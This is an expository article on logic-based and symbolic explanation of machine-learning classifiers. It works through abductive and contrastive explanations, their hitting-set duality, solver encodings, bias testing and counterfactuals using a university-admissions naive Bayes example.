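# Logic-based explanation of machine-learning models and symbolic explanation of neural networks

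## Classifiers, logic and explanation: the background

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Two of its branches work with logic and symbols. In logic-based explanation, researchers translate a trained machine-learning model into logical or arithmetical constraints, then prove which parts of an input force the model's decision or could change it. In symbolic explanation, researchers describe a neural network in terms that people can read, such as rules, named concepts or arguments for and against an output. Researchers in both branches usually motivate their work with decisions that matter to people, such as refusing a loan or recommending an operation.

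### Features, classifiers and one decision

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) defines the basic terms in a form that much of the literature shares. A *feature* is one property of the thing to classify, such as an applicant's age, and its *domain* is the set of values it can take. The *feature space* contains every combination of those values, including combinations never observed. A *classifier* is a function that assigns each point of the feature space to one of several classes. An *instance* is one point together with the class it receives. Someone seeking an explanation starts from an instance and asks, for example, why this applicant, with these values, got this decision.

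Nothing in the definition of a classifier mentions its inner workings. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, build on exactly this point. However a program arrives at its yes or no, it fixes a function from feature values to decisions, and one can reason about that function directly. Their running example is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features:

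- W: the applicant has work experience.
- F: this is the applicant's first application.
- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam.
- G: the applicant's grades meet the university's expectation.

The classifier is a naive Bayes model, so it treats the features as independent of one another within each class. It starts from a 30% probability of admission, or odds of 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43, and multiplies the odds by one factor per feature. Work experience has a false-positive rate of 0.10 and a false-negative rate of 0.04, so W = 1 multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.10 = 9.6 and W = 0 multiplies them by 0.04/0.90 ≈ 0.044. The other features work the same way with their own rates. For an applicant with work experience and a first application, but a failed exam and poor grades, the final odds are about 0.34, or a probability of about 0.26. This is below the admission threshold of 0.50, so the classifier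 rejects the applicant.

Shih and colleagues list the probabilities for all 16 possible applicants:

| W | F | E | With G = 1 | With G = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0426, reject | 0.0002, reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1438, reject | 0.0006, reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2933, reject | 0.0016, reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6105, **admit** | 0.0060, reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9057, **admit** | 0.0354, reject |
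| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9732, **admit** | 0.1218, reject |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9890, **admit** | 0.2552, reject |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9971, **admit** | 0.5642, **admit** |

Six of the 16 get in. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", one formula covers them:

admit = (W ∧ G) ∨ (F ∧ E ∧ G) ∨ (W ∧ F ∧ E)

The formula contains no probabilities but gives the same decision as the naive Bayes model on every input. It loses the margin, since its output is the same for the applicant at 0.5642 and the applicant at 0.9971. The classifier is also *monotone*, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an admission into a rejection.

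### Proving things about a model, or describing it

An exact formula makes it possible to prove statements about single decisions. For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee the decision, because they make the first bracket of the formula true whatever F and E are. A set of features like {W, G} is an *abductive explanation* if their values guarantee the decision and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. The guarantee covers every point of the feature space that shares those values. It concerns only the classifier's decision, not whether the university should admit such applicants.

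The other direction starts from a neural network, which computes its output by passing numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Researchers call such a model *sub-symbolic* because its individual weights and activations have no assigned meaning. A network could reproduce all 16 admissions decisions without any part of it standing for "W and G". Explaining the network symbolically means finding a description in readable terms and establishing how well it fits. Rule extraction, for example, looks for if-then rules that reproduce the network's outputs, and argumentation represents the considerations for and against an output as a graph.

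Suppose somebody describes the admissions classifier with the rule "admit exactly when W and G both hold". The rule is a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates another one. It matches the classifier on 14 of the 16 inputs but rejects two applicants the classifier admits, the one who lacks only W and the one who lacks only G. Its *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the two agree, is therefore 87.5%. That figure depends on which inputs are counted, and the rule does worse on real applications if applicants with three strong features and one weak one are common. A description is *faithful* in a stronger sense if it matches what the model computes, not just its outputs on some test data.

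### Implication, entailment and satisfiability

The proofs in the first direction need three notions from logic. An implication, "if p then q", is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore equivalent to "not p, or q", and does not mean that p causes q. A set of formulas is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values to the variables makes them all true. A set of premises *entails* a conclusion if every assignment that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true.

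Entailment is a claim about every assignment, but the standard way to check it is to search for a single exception, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion are together unsatisfiable. In an example from *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), "if a then b" and "not b" entail "not a". Adding a to these premises makes them unsatisfiable, since a and "if a then b" force b to be true, which "not b" forbids. The example also contains an unrelated fourth statement, c. Deleting c leaves the conflict in place, while deleting any of the other three statements removes it. Computing a minimal explanation amounts to finding the statements in a set that cannot be deleted without removing the conflict.

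A *solver* is a program that carries out the search. The main kinds differ in the constraints they accept:

- A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables. It returns an assignment that satisfies the formula or reports that there is none.
- An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that also contain statements from a background theory, most often arithmetic, such as 2.5x + 3.1y ≥ 6.
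- A mixed-integer linear programming solver takes linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers and others may be any real number. It can also search for the solution that makes a given linear quantity as small or as large as possible.

The choice of solver depends on the model. Marques-Silva reports that propositional encodings, and therefore SAT solvers, are enough for random forests that decide by majority vote, while the first encodings of boosted trees, which add up numerical outputs, used SMT. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) encodes neural networks as mixed-integer programs. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) explains that ordinary linear programming is enough for a linear classifier.

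For many of these problems, every known method can take time exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case. Marques-Silva, who worked on SAT solvers in the 1990s, argues that people give this too much weight. The simplex algorithm for linear programming also takes exponential time in the worst case, but almost never does in practice. This is a fair point about solvers in general, but the only way to find out how long a solver will take on a particular model is to run it.

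### Asking for a counterexample

To test whether some feature values guarantee a decision, one gives the solver the encoded model, those values, and a constraint requiring a different decision. If no assignment satisfies all three, the values guarantee the decision. Any assignment that does is a counterexample.

For the admissions classifier, "reject" means that all three brackets of the formula fail. Written as constraints:

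- not W, or not G;
- not F, or not E, or not G;
- not W, or not F, or not E.

Setting W = 1 and G = 1 violates the first constraint, so no counterexample exists and {W, G} guarantees admission. If W = 1 and E = 1 instead, the third constraint forces F = 0 and the first forces G = 0. The solver returns the applicant with only W and E, whose probability in the table is 0.1218, so work experience and a passed exam do not guarantee admission. The counterexample is also useful because it shows a way for the decision to change.

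With 16 inputs a person can read all this off the table. Shih and colleagues could still enumerate every input of a classifier with 16 binary features, which has 65,536 of them, but each further feature doubles the number, and a real-valued feature makes it infinite. The solver's query stays the same. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, write a small decision tree over age and income as four implications:

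- if Age ≥ 30 and Income ≥ 50k, the output is −1;
- if Age ≥ 30 and Income < 50k, the output is 1;
- if 25 ≤ Age < 30, the output is 3;
- if Age < 25, the output is −2.

In their setting, this tree is part of a larger model that adds up the outputs of all its trees and takes the sign of the sum as the class. If this tree were the whole model, a person aged 40 with an income of 60k would get −1, the negative class. To check whether the age alone guarantees that class, we can fix Age = 40 and ask an SMT solver for an income that gives an output of at least 0. The solver can return 30k, where the output is 1, so the age alone is not enough. For a person aged 20, the same query has no solution, so the age alone guarantees the negative class. The solver can establish this without trying the possible incomes one at a time.

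Such a proof explains the deployed model only if the encoding matches that model, and it covers only the property specified in the query. Chagas and colleagues point out that the usual query checks whether the predicted class stays the same but not how confident the model is, so the same explanation can cover both a near-certain decision and a borderline one.

### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Most explanations used in practice come from methods that estimate instead of proving, and three of these methods recur as points of comparison. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum to the results, with copies close to the original counting for more. The weights in this sum are the explanation. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee,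 2017), also gives each feature a number. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's feature values one at a time, records how each one shifts the expected output, and averages the shifts over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which SHAP approximates because it is hard to compute exactly. Anchors, introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), returns an if-then rule instead of numbers. When the rule's conditions hold and the rest of the input varies at random, the model should give the same output with high probability, at least 0.95 in the paper's experiments. The method estimates that probability by sampling and adds conditions until the samples give enough confidence that the rule meets the threshold.

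LIME and SHAP are *feature attribution* methods, which score every feature, while Anchors and abductive explanations are forms of *feature selection*, which picks out a set of features. LIME, Anchors and the general-purpose version of SHAP only need to run the model, so they apply to systems that no current solver could handle. However, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum for LIME to find.

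Anchors comes closest to a logical guarantee, but its rules can still have exceptions, as the admissions classifier shows. For the applicant with all four features, the rule "W and E" predicts admission, which is correct unless F and G are both missing. If all four combinations of F and G are equally likely, the rule holds 75% of the time and Anchors would reject it. If only 3% of the sampled applicants lack both F and G, the rule holds 97% of the time and counts as an anchor, although the solver finds the counterexample immediately. An abductive explanation holds 100% of the time whatever the distribution, as Shih and colleagues note. Which kind of explanation a person should want depends on whether the 3% of exceptions matter.

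### From expert systems to 2018 and 2019

Research on explanation began with symbolic systems. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s drew conclusions from explicit rules, and the first generation explained a conclusion by showing the rules that had led to it. These explanations left out the system's goals and strategy, so a second generation added explanations of problem-solving strategy, as Čyras and colleagues describe. They also doubt that a system is explainable just because it is symbolic.

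Logicians were meanwhile studying explanation as a form of inference. *Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it, and Ignatiev and colleagues trace its use for computing explanations to work by Shanahan in 1989 and Marquis in 1991. To explain models without readable rules, researchers imitated them with simpler models. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik trained a decision tree to copy a black-box model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues later objected, in the Anchors paper, that a simple copy cannot fully capture a complex model and that users cannot tell where the copy is wrong.

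Marques-Silva dates the logical study of trained classifiers, in its present form, to two papers from 2018. Shih and colleagues extended a 2003 algorithm by Chan and Darwiche that converts a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one feature after another and ends in yes or no. They could then compute explanations efficiently from the diagram. Ignatiev and colleagues objected that such a diagram can grow exponentially large and that the method was specific to Bayesian networks. They instead represented the model as a set of constraints and used a solver to answer queries about it. Their paper appeared in November 2018 and at the AAAI conference in 2019. Both papers define the same explanations, the first in terms of Boolean functions and the second in terms of abduction. Marques-Silva reports that by 2024 there were fast algorithms for decision trees, naive Bayes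 models and monotone classifiers, and practical encodings for random forests and boosted trees. Medium and large neural networks had been a difficulty since 2019.

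## Features that suffice for a decision and features that would change it

A *contrastive explanation* is the counterpart of an abductive explanation such as {W, G} for the applicant with all four features. It names features whose values would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) matches abductive explanations to the question "Why?" and contrastive explanations to "Why not?", as in "why not some other decision?"

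### The two definitions

Let κ be the classifier, v the input to explain, vᵢ its value for feature i, and c = κ(v) the decision. A set X of features *suffices* for the decision if

> for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. A set Y of features *can change* the decision if

> for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

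A contrastive explanation is a set of features such that changing their values can change the decision, and no proper subset is enough to do so. Papers in this field use the term "weak contrastive explanation" for a set that can change the decision but may contain superfluous features.

If X suffices, the decision stays the same for every combination of values of the other features. For Y to count as able to change the decision, it is enough that one combination of new values for Y changes it while the other features stay fixed, even if other new values for Y do not.

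A set of features that suffices for a decision still suffices when more features are added, and a set that can change the decision still can. Checking that either kind of set is minimal therefore only requires testing the removal of each feature on its own, because if no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be either.

### One admitted applicant

Take the university applicant with all four features: work experience (W), a first application (F), a passed exam (E) and good grades (G). The classifier is monotone, so the worst case for admission is that every free feature drops to 0. One probability from the table of 16 applicants therefore settles each set. No single feature is enough, since the best of them, good grades alone, gives 0.0426. Losing a single feature never costs the applicant the place either, since the lowest probability after one loss is 0.5642. The pairs are more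 interesting:

| Pair | Only this pair stays at 1 | Only this pair drops to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W, F | 0.2552, reject | 0.1438, reject |
| W, E | 0.1218, reject | 0.2933, reject |
| W, G | 0.9057, **admit** | 0.0060, reject |
| F, E | 0.0060, reject | 0.9057, **admit** |
| F, G | 0.2933, reject | 0.1218, reject |
| E, G | 0.1438, reject | 0.2552, reject |

In the middle column, {W, G} is the only sufficient pair. Among the sets of three that do not contain it, {W, F, E} gives 0.5642 and {F, E, G} gives 0.6105, so both suffice. The abductive explanations are {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}.

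In the right-hand column, every pair except {F, E} leads to rejection. The contrastive explanations are {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. There are no larger ones, because any three features include one of these pairs. The pair {W, G} is on both lists because having both work experience and good grades guarantees admission, and losing both would lead to rejection.

### Each list determines the other

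A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one member with each set in the family. The abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

The proof has two steps and uses the fact that Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y do not suffice for it. Replacing X with "the features outside Y" in the definition of sufficiency and negating the result gives the definition of being able to change the decision.

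- Every sufficient set X hits every contrastive explanation Y. If they shared no feature, X would lie entirely outside Y, so the features outside Y would suffice, and Y could not change the decision after all.
- Every set H that hits all the contrastive explanations suffices. If it did not, the features outside H could change the decision. They would then include a contrastive explanation, and H would miss it.

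So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that the minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

For the applicant above, a hitting set must share at least one feature with each of the contrastive explanations {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G}. A hitting set without W needs F, E and G, and one without G needs W, F and E. If a set contains both W and G, it needs no other features. The minimal hitting sets are therefore the three abductive explanations, {F, E, G}, {W, F, E} and {W, G}. Conversely, {F, E} is not contrastive because it shares no feature with the abductive explanation {W, G}.

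Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, traces the result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis and credits a 2020 paper with proving it for classifiers. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends it to inputs with some unspecified feature values. Algorithms that list explanations rely heavily on the result.

### Prime implicants

Abductive explanations correspond to an older concept in logic, the prime implicant, which is where the name "PI-explanation" comes from. An *implicant* of a formula is a combination of feature values that makes the formula true whatever the remaining features are. It is *prime* if removing any of those values would leave a combination that is no longer an implicant. The abductive explanations of an admission are the prime implicants of the admission formula that match the applicant. For a rejection, they are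 the matching prime implicants of the formula's negation.

The admission formula has three prime implicants, which are its three brackets, and the applicant with all four features matches every one. Its negation has five prime implicants. In the table by Shih and colleagues, all five apply to the applicant with none of the four features, and they involve the same five pairs of features as the contrastive explanations above. The pairs are the same because the formula is monotone, so if losing W and F is enough for the strongest applicant to be rejected, lacking them is enough for any applicant to be rejected. Together, these eight explanations cover all 16 decisions.

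The brackets of a correct formula don't always show every explanation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), where ¬ means "not". If X, Y and Z are all true, the set {X, Z} suffices to make the formula true, as the first bracket shows. The set {X, Y} also suffices, because one of the brackets then holds whether Z is true or false, but neither bracket contains both X and Y.

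### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and *necessary* if it occurs in all of them. For the applicant with all four features, each feature occurs in two of the three abductive explanations, so all four are relevant and none is necessary.

The same features are relevant whether we use abductive or contrastive explanations. If a feature i belongs to an abductive explanation X, which is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, then removing i from X leaves some contrastive explanation unhit, and that explanation must contain i. The converse follows by swapping the two kinds of explanation. A feature i is necessary exactly when {i} hits every abductive explanation. This makes {i} a contrastive explanation, so changing i alone can change the decision.

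One rejected applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. The only abductive explanation for this rejection is {E, G}, so both features are necessary, and correcting either one would get the applicant in. W and F are irrelevant here, although they matter in other rejections.

Marques-Silva uses a toy classifier that shows two ways of being irrelevant. It decides whether an animal is a dolphin by trying rules in order:

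1. If it has gills, no.
2. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, yes.
3. Otherwise, if its length is 4, no.
4. Otherwise, yes.

The possible lengths are 3, 4 and 5, and a fourth feature records whether the animal has a beak. For an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5, the answer is yes, and the only abductive explanation is {gills, length}. The beak is irrelevant because no rule uses it. The classifier tests the teeth in reaching this answer, but they are irrelevant here because the answer would also be yes with many teeth. For an animal of length 4 without gills, the answer would depend on the teeth.

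Changing several necessary features together can leave the output unchanged. In an example by Darwiche and Hirth, the classifier outputs yes if X, Y and Z are all true, or if Z is true and both X and Y are false. When all three are true, the only abductive explanation is {X, Y, Z}, so every feature is necessary and flipping any one of them changes the output. Flipping X and Y together leaves the output at yes because the second condition then holds.

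### Thirty explanations of one decision

A decision based on 16 features can have many more explanations than one based on four. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91.0% accuracy. The classifier correctly identified the party of one Republican congressman who had voted on all 16 issues, and this decision has 30 abductive explanations.

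The two shortest explanations contain nine votes each. One consists of four yes votes (on a physician fee freeze, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under Superfund, and crime) and five no votes (on the budget resolution, an anti-satellite test ban, aid to the Nicaraguan contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports). Given these nine votes, the other seven cannot change the classification. The classifier as a whole has 506 explanations, of which 308 contain ten votes and none contains fewer than nine.

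Shih and colleagues also compute a different kind of explanation, based on the smallest number of yes votes the prediction needs. This congressman's prediction needs three of the seven, for example those on physician fees, El Salvador and crime. He would still be classified as a Republican if the other four were all reversed. Three votes are much easier to take in than nine, but this explanation assumes that all nine no votes stay the same. The prediction might also change if only some of the four were reversed, because the classifier is not monotone.

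Someone who asks for the reason and is given one of 30 gets a true answer, but whoever built the explainer chose which one, and that choice can mislead. Suppose the admissions office tells the applicant who lacks all four features that W = 0 and F = 0 were enough for rejection. This is correct, and the applicant may reasonably get some work experience. The probability then rises from 0.0002 to 0.0354, which is still a rejection because {F, G} and {E, G} also suffice for it. To get in, the applicant has to change at least one feature in each of the five abductive explanations. By duality, this means changing all the features in a contrastive explanation, such as {W, G}. I would therefore be wary of any system that offers a single abductive explanation as advice.

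Darwiche and Hirth define a decision as made "because" of some feature values only if these form its only abductive explanation. Ten of the 16 admissions decisions have a single explanation, but the admission of the applicant with all four features has more than one. On their account, one can still say that this applicant would be admitted even with poor grades, because of the work experience, the first application and the passed exam. This is legitimate because {W, F, E} is the only explanation left once the grades are poor.

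### The complete reason

One can report all the abductive explanations for a decision instead of choosing one. Darwiche and Hirth call these sufficient reasons, and they define the *complete reason* for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". For the applicant whose only strength is work experience, the sufficient reasons for rejection are {F, G} and {E, G}, so the complete reason is "G = 0, and either F = 0 or E = 0". Its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons, so they can all be recovered from it.

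A complete reason can be short even when the list of sufficient reasons is very long, as Darwiche and Ji (2022) also point out in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. For example, a classifier might take 20 pairs of binary features and approve an input if each pair contains at least one 1. When all 40 features are 1, a sufficient reason picks one feature from each pair. There are therefore 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, more than a million, but the complete reason contains each feature only once.

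The contrastive explanations are in there too. For the applicant with all four features, the complete reason can take the form

(W ∨ F) ∧ (W ∨ E) ∧ (W ∨ G) ∧ (F ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ G),

with one bracket for each contrastive explanation. Logicians call such brackets *prime implicates*. The terminology is a trap here: Darwiche and Ji use "necessary reasons" for contrastive explanations, while Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" for a sufficient reason that has no rivals.

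Once the classifier is in the form of a suitable logical circuit, extracting the complete reason takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Converting the classifier is the difficult step because the circuit, like the decision diagrams of 2018, can grow exponentially large.

### Detecting bias

Sufficient reasons also give a test for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature *protected* if the classifier should not use it, with gender, ethnicity and zip code as examples. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature. This is the hitting-set duality again, since a biased decision is one that the protected features together can change.

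One example is a classifier that admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features.

- Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for admission are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}. Each contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased, although no single protected feature occurs in both.
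- Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The first contains no protected feature, so this decision is unbiased.

Lisa's case still shows that the classifier is biased. Darwiche and Hirth prove that if at least one sufficient reason for a decision includes a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision for some applicant, even if the decision being explained is unbiased. Here, the classifier admits Heather and rejects Nancy, who differ only in hometown. Both have good grades and failed the exam.

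An auditor who finds one sufficient reason without protected features can conclude that the decision is unbiased. A sufficient reason with a protected feature shows that the classifier is biased, but to show that the decision itself is biased, the auditor needs all the sufficient reasons or the complete reason. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, recommends the complete reason because a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons.

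The test is limited to protected features that the classifier receives as inputs. A classifier that doesn't take gender as an input therefore passes the test for gender, even if its other inputs are strongly correlated with gender.

### Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals

A contrastive explanation names features, while a counterfactual names a new input, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The difference hardly shows with yes-or-no features, because each has only one other value. It is clearer in the dolphin example, where {length} is a contrastive explanation, but changing the length from 5 to 3 leaves the answer at yes, and only a length of 4 changes it to no. "The same animal with length 4" is therefore a counterfactual.

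Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work out how the two are related. They start from the account of the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. A *closest-world* explanation lists every differently classified input at the smallest distance from the original. For the rejected applicant with work experience and a first application, it amounts to "if the applicant had passed the exam or had good grades". For the applicant with none of the four features, the closest admitted applicant has W and G. This excludes the contrastive explanations {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, which need three changes instead of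 two.

Listing every closest input can take a great deal of computation, so Ignatiev and colleagues propose a smaller object, the *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*. It specifies which features to change, which values to give them, and which other features to hold fixed. The new decision is then certain whatever values the remaining features take. For the same rejected applicant, one such explanation changes G to 1 and keeps W at 1, which guarantees admission whatever the values of F and E.

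To construct the counterfactual, one starts with a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the changed decision, then looks for an abductive explanation of the new decision that includes the changed features. In the example this is {W, G}, and the applicant has to keep W, which did not change, as it is. The paper proves that such an abductive explanation always exists. It also proves that the minimal sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the counterfactual adds the new values and a wider guarantee but no new sets of features.

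The experiments cover 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. On boosted trees, the method finished every case, taking a median of 0.5 seconds. Enumerating the closest worlds hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases, and one completed list contained 17,697 inputs. The median explanation changed a single feature and held seven fixed, and on average 58% of the features were free.

The guarantee is narrower for neural networks. With the basic method, only 17% of the features were free on average, and in 22% of cases the explanation covered only the new input. The networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the speed results are weak evidence about large ones.

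Ignatiev and colleagues also tested DiCE, a popular program that searches for counterfactual inputs without a guarantee. They computed an abductive explanation for each input that DiCE returned. On boosted trees, the explanation omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed in 22.6% of cases. In those cases, a person following DiCE's suggestion would have made a change that the new decision did not depend on, given the other feature values.

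### The dispute over the word "abduction"

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) write in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that the field has "misused" the term "abductive". They argue that abduction in logic is not restricted to data points, whereas an abductive explanation always starts from one and fixes features to its exact values. They also object on practical grounds that an explanation that fixes a real-valued feature, such as cholesterol level, to one value gives no guarantee for a slightly higher value. And because such an explanation constrains features one at a time, it cannot express that a decision depends on a relation between age and cholesterol.

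A *space explanation* is any formula that guarantees the predicted class, including inequalities that combine several features. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, abductive explanations freed 38% of the features on average and left the rest at their exact values. Most variants of space explanation let every feature vary. The variant compared directly with abductive explanations averaged 51 inequalities, against about eight fixed values. Exhaustive simplification reduced some variants to about four inequalities, but it did not finish in time on the two larger networks.

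Marques-Silva calls the objection to the name a "disconcerting qualm" and answers it with a reduction. In the standard definition from 1995, an abduction problem consists of a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. To fit a classifier into this scheme:

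- The theory is the logical encoding of the model.
- Hypothesis hᵢ states that feature i has the value vᵢ.
- The observation is that the model outputs c.

Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory, because the input v satisfies them all. A set entails the observation exactly when its features suffice for the decision, so the minimal solutions are the abductive explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the same argument in an appendix.

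The reduction is correct, and I think it settles that the name is legitimate, because the definition of abduction leaves the choice of hypotheses open and "feature i has the value vᵢ" is a permissible choice. The case is unusual, though, because every hypothesis is known to be true from the start, so the consistency condition rules nothing out and the task is only to select among known facts. A doctor reasoning from symptoms to an illness, by contrast, does not know beforehand which hypothesis is true and has to rule out those that conflict with what is known.

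The reply does not answer the practical complaint, which is about which hypotheses are worth having. Marques-Silva points out that researchers have since replaced "equals" with other relations, so that an explanation can give a range of values. This handles the case of a slightly higher cholesterol level, but not relations between features.

### Whether a sufficient condition answers "why?"

Even if everyone agrees on the name, one can doubt that a sufficient set explains anything. {W, G} guarantees admission for the applicant with all four features, but that applicant would still get in if only W or only G were removed. If an explanation must name a feature that made the difference, neither W nor G qualifies. The set also leaves out part of the model's computation. The naive Bayes classifier multiplied the odds by 3.5 for the first application and by about 2.7 for the passed exam, but {W,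 G} includes neither feature. Any model that made the same 16 decisions would get the same explanations, however it computed the decisions.

Defenders have a good answer to the part of the objection about difference-making. No single feature made the difference for this applicant, so an account that required one could not explain the decision. Minimality also excludes unnecessary features, because without either W or G, the other would no longer guarantee the decision for every applicant who shares it. Contrastive explanations show what would have made a difference, and by duality, a full list of either kind of explanation contains the same information as a full list of the other.

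Treating sufficiency as explanatory has some philosophical backing. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) credits Hintikka and Halonen with the idea that an *interpolant* can serve as an explanation. An interpolant is an intermediate statement that follows from the premises, entails the conclusion, and uses only vocabulary that the two share. "W = 1 and G = 1" is an interpolant because it follows from the applicant's record and entails the admission. It leaves out the rest of the record, which the inference does not need.

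An abductive explanation concerns the function from inputs to decisions, so it explains well which facts about an applicant settle the decision. It does not explain how the model arrived at its output, or why training produced a model that weighs grades so heavily, because the function alone does not determine either.

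## How minimal explanations are computed and what they cost

A solver can check whether a set of features suffices for a decision, but a program still has to choose which sets to check. The number and difficulty of these checks depend on the model and on whether the user wants any minimal explanation or a smallest one.

### Deleting one feature at a time

The standard method, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to classifiers in 2018, starts from the full set of features, since the full set always suffices. For each feature in turn, the program does the following:

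1. It frees the feature and holds the others still in the set at their values.
2. It asks the solver for a counterexample.
3. If there is none, it drops the feature for good. Otherwise it puts the feature back.

The table shows the worst-case probability of admission at each step for the applicant with all four features, under two orders of testing. In the worst case, every free feature is 0.

| Step | Order W, F, E, G: still fixed | Outcome | Order F, E, W, G: still fixed | Outcome |
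| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | F, E, G | 0.6105, drop W | W, E, G | 0.9732, drop F |
| 2 | E, G | 0.1438, keep F | W, G | 0.9057, drop E |
| 3 | F, G | 0.2933, keep E | G | 0.0426, keep W |
| 4 | F, E | 0.0060, keep G | W | 0.0354, keep G |
| Result | {F, E, G} | | {W, G} | |

For this applicant, the first feature tested determines the explanation. Starting with W always gives {F, E, G}, starting with G gives {W, F, E}, and starting with F or E gives {W, G}. A developer can therefore choose which true explanation the applicant sees by first testing the features that would be least useful to the applicant.

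One pass is enough, because the program keeps a feature only when the remaining features do not suffice without it, and later deletions cannot make them suffice. The pass takes one sufficiency check per feature. To find a contrastive explanation, the program starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if the decision can still change afterward. In the order W, F, E, G, this leaves E and G free, so the explanation is {E, G}.

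### Finding a smallest explanation

Deletion can miss the smallest explanation, as the first order shows. To find one, Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets. The program proposes a set of features and the solver looks for a counterexample. Any counterexample differs from the applicant on some features, and a correct explanation must contain at least one of them, or it would not rule that counterexample out. The program records those features as a set to hit, then proposes a smallest set that hits everything recorded so far. One possible run is:

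1. The program proposes the empty set. The solver returns the applicant with none of the four features, so the first set to hit is {W, F, E, G}.
2. It proposes {W}. The solver returns the applicant with only W and E, which adds {F, G}.
3. It proposes {G}. The solver returns the applicant with only F and G, which adds {W, E}.
4. It proposes {W, G}, and no counterexample exists.

No single feature belongs to all three recorded sets, so every explanation must have at least two features. In step 4 the program could have proposed {E, G}, which would have failed and required another round. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the number of features. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that adds features to a failed proposal until adding any other feature would make it sufficient. The features left out then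 form a contrastive explanation. Because this set is smaller, recording it rules out more proposals.

### Listing all explanations

The MARCO algorithm finds abductive and contrastive explanations in one search. In each round, it picks a set of features that is not yet settled and tests whether the set suffices for the prediction. If it does, MARCO shrinks the set to an abductive explanation and marks every set containing that explanation as settled. If it doesn't, MARCO enlarges the set as far as it can without making it sufficient. The features left out form a contrastive explanation, and MARCO marks every subset of the enlarged set as settled. For the admitted applicant, the search ends after eight rounds with three abductive and five contrastive explanations.

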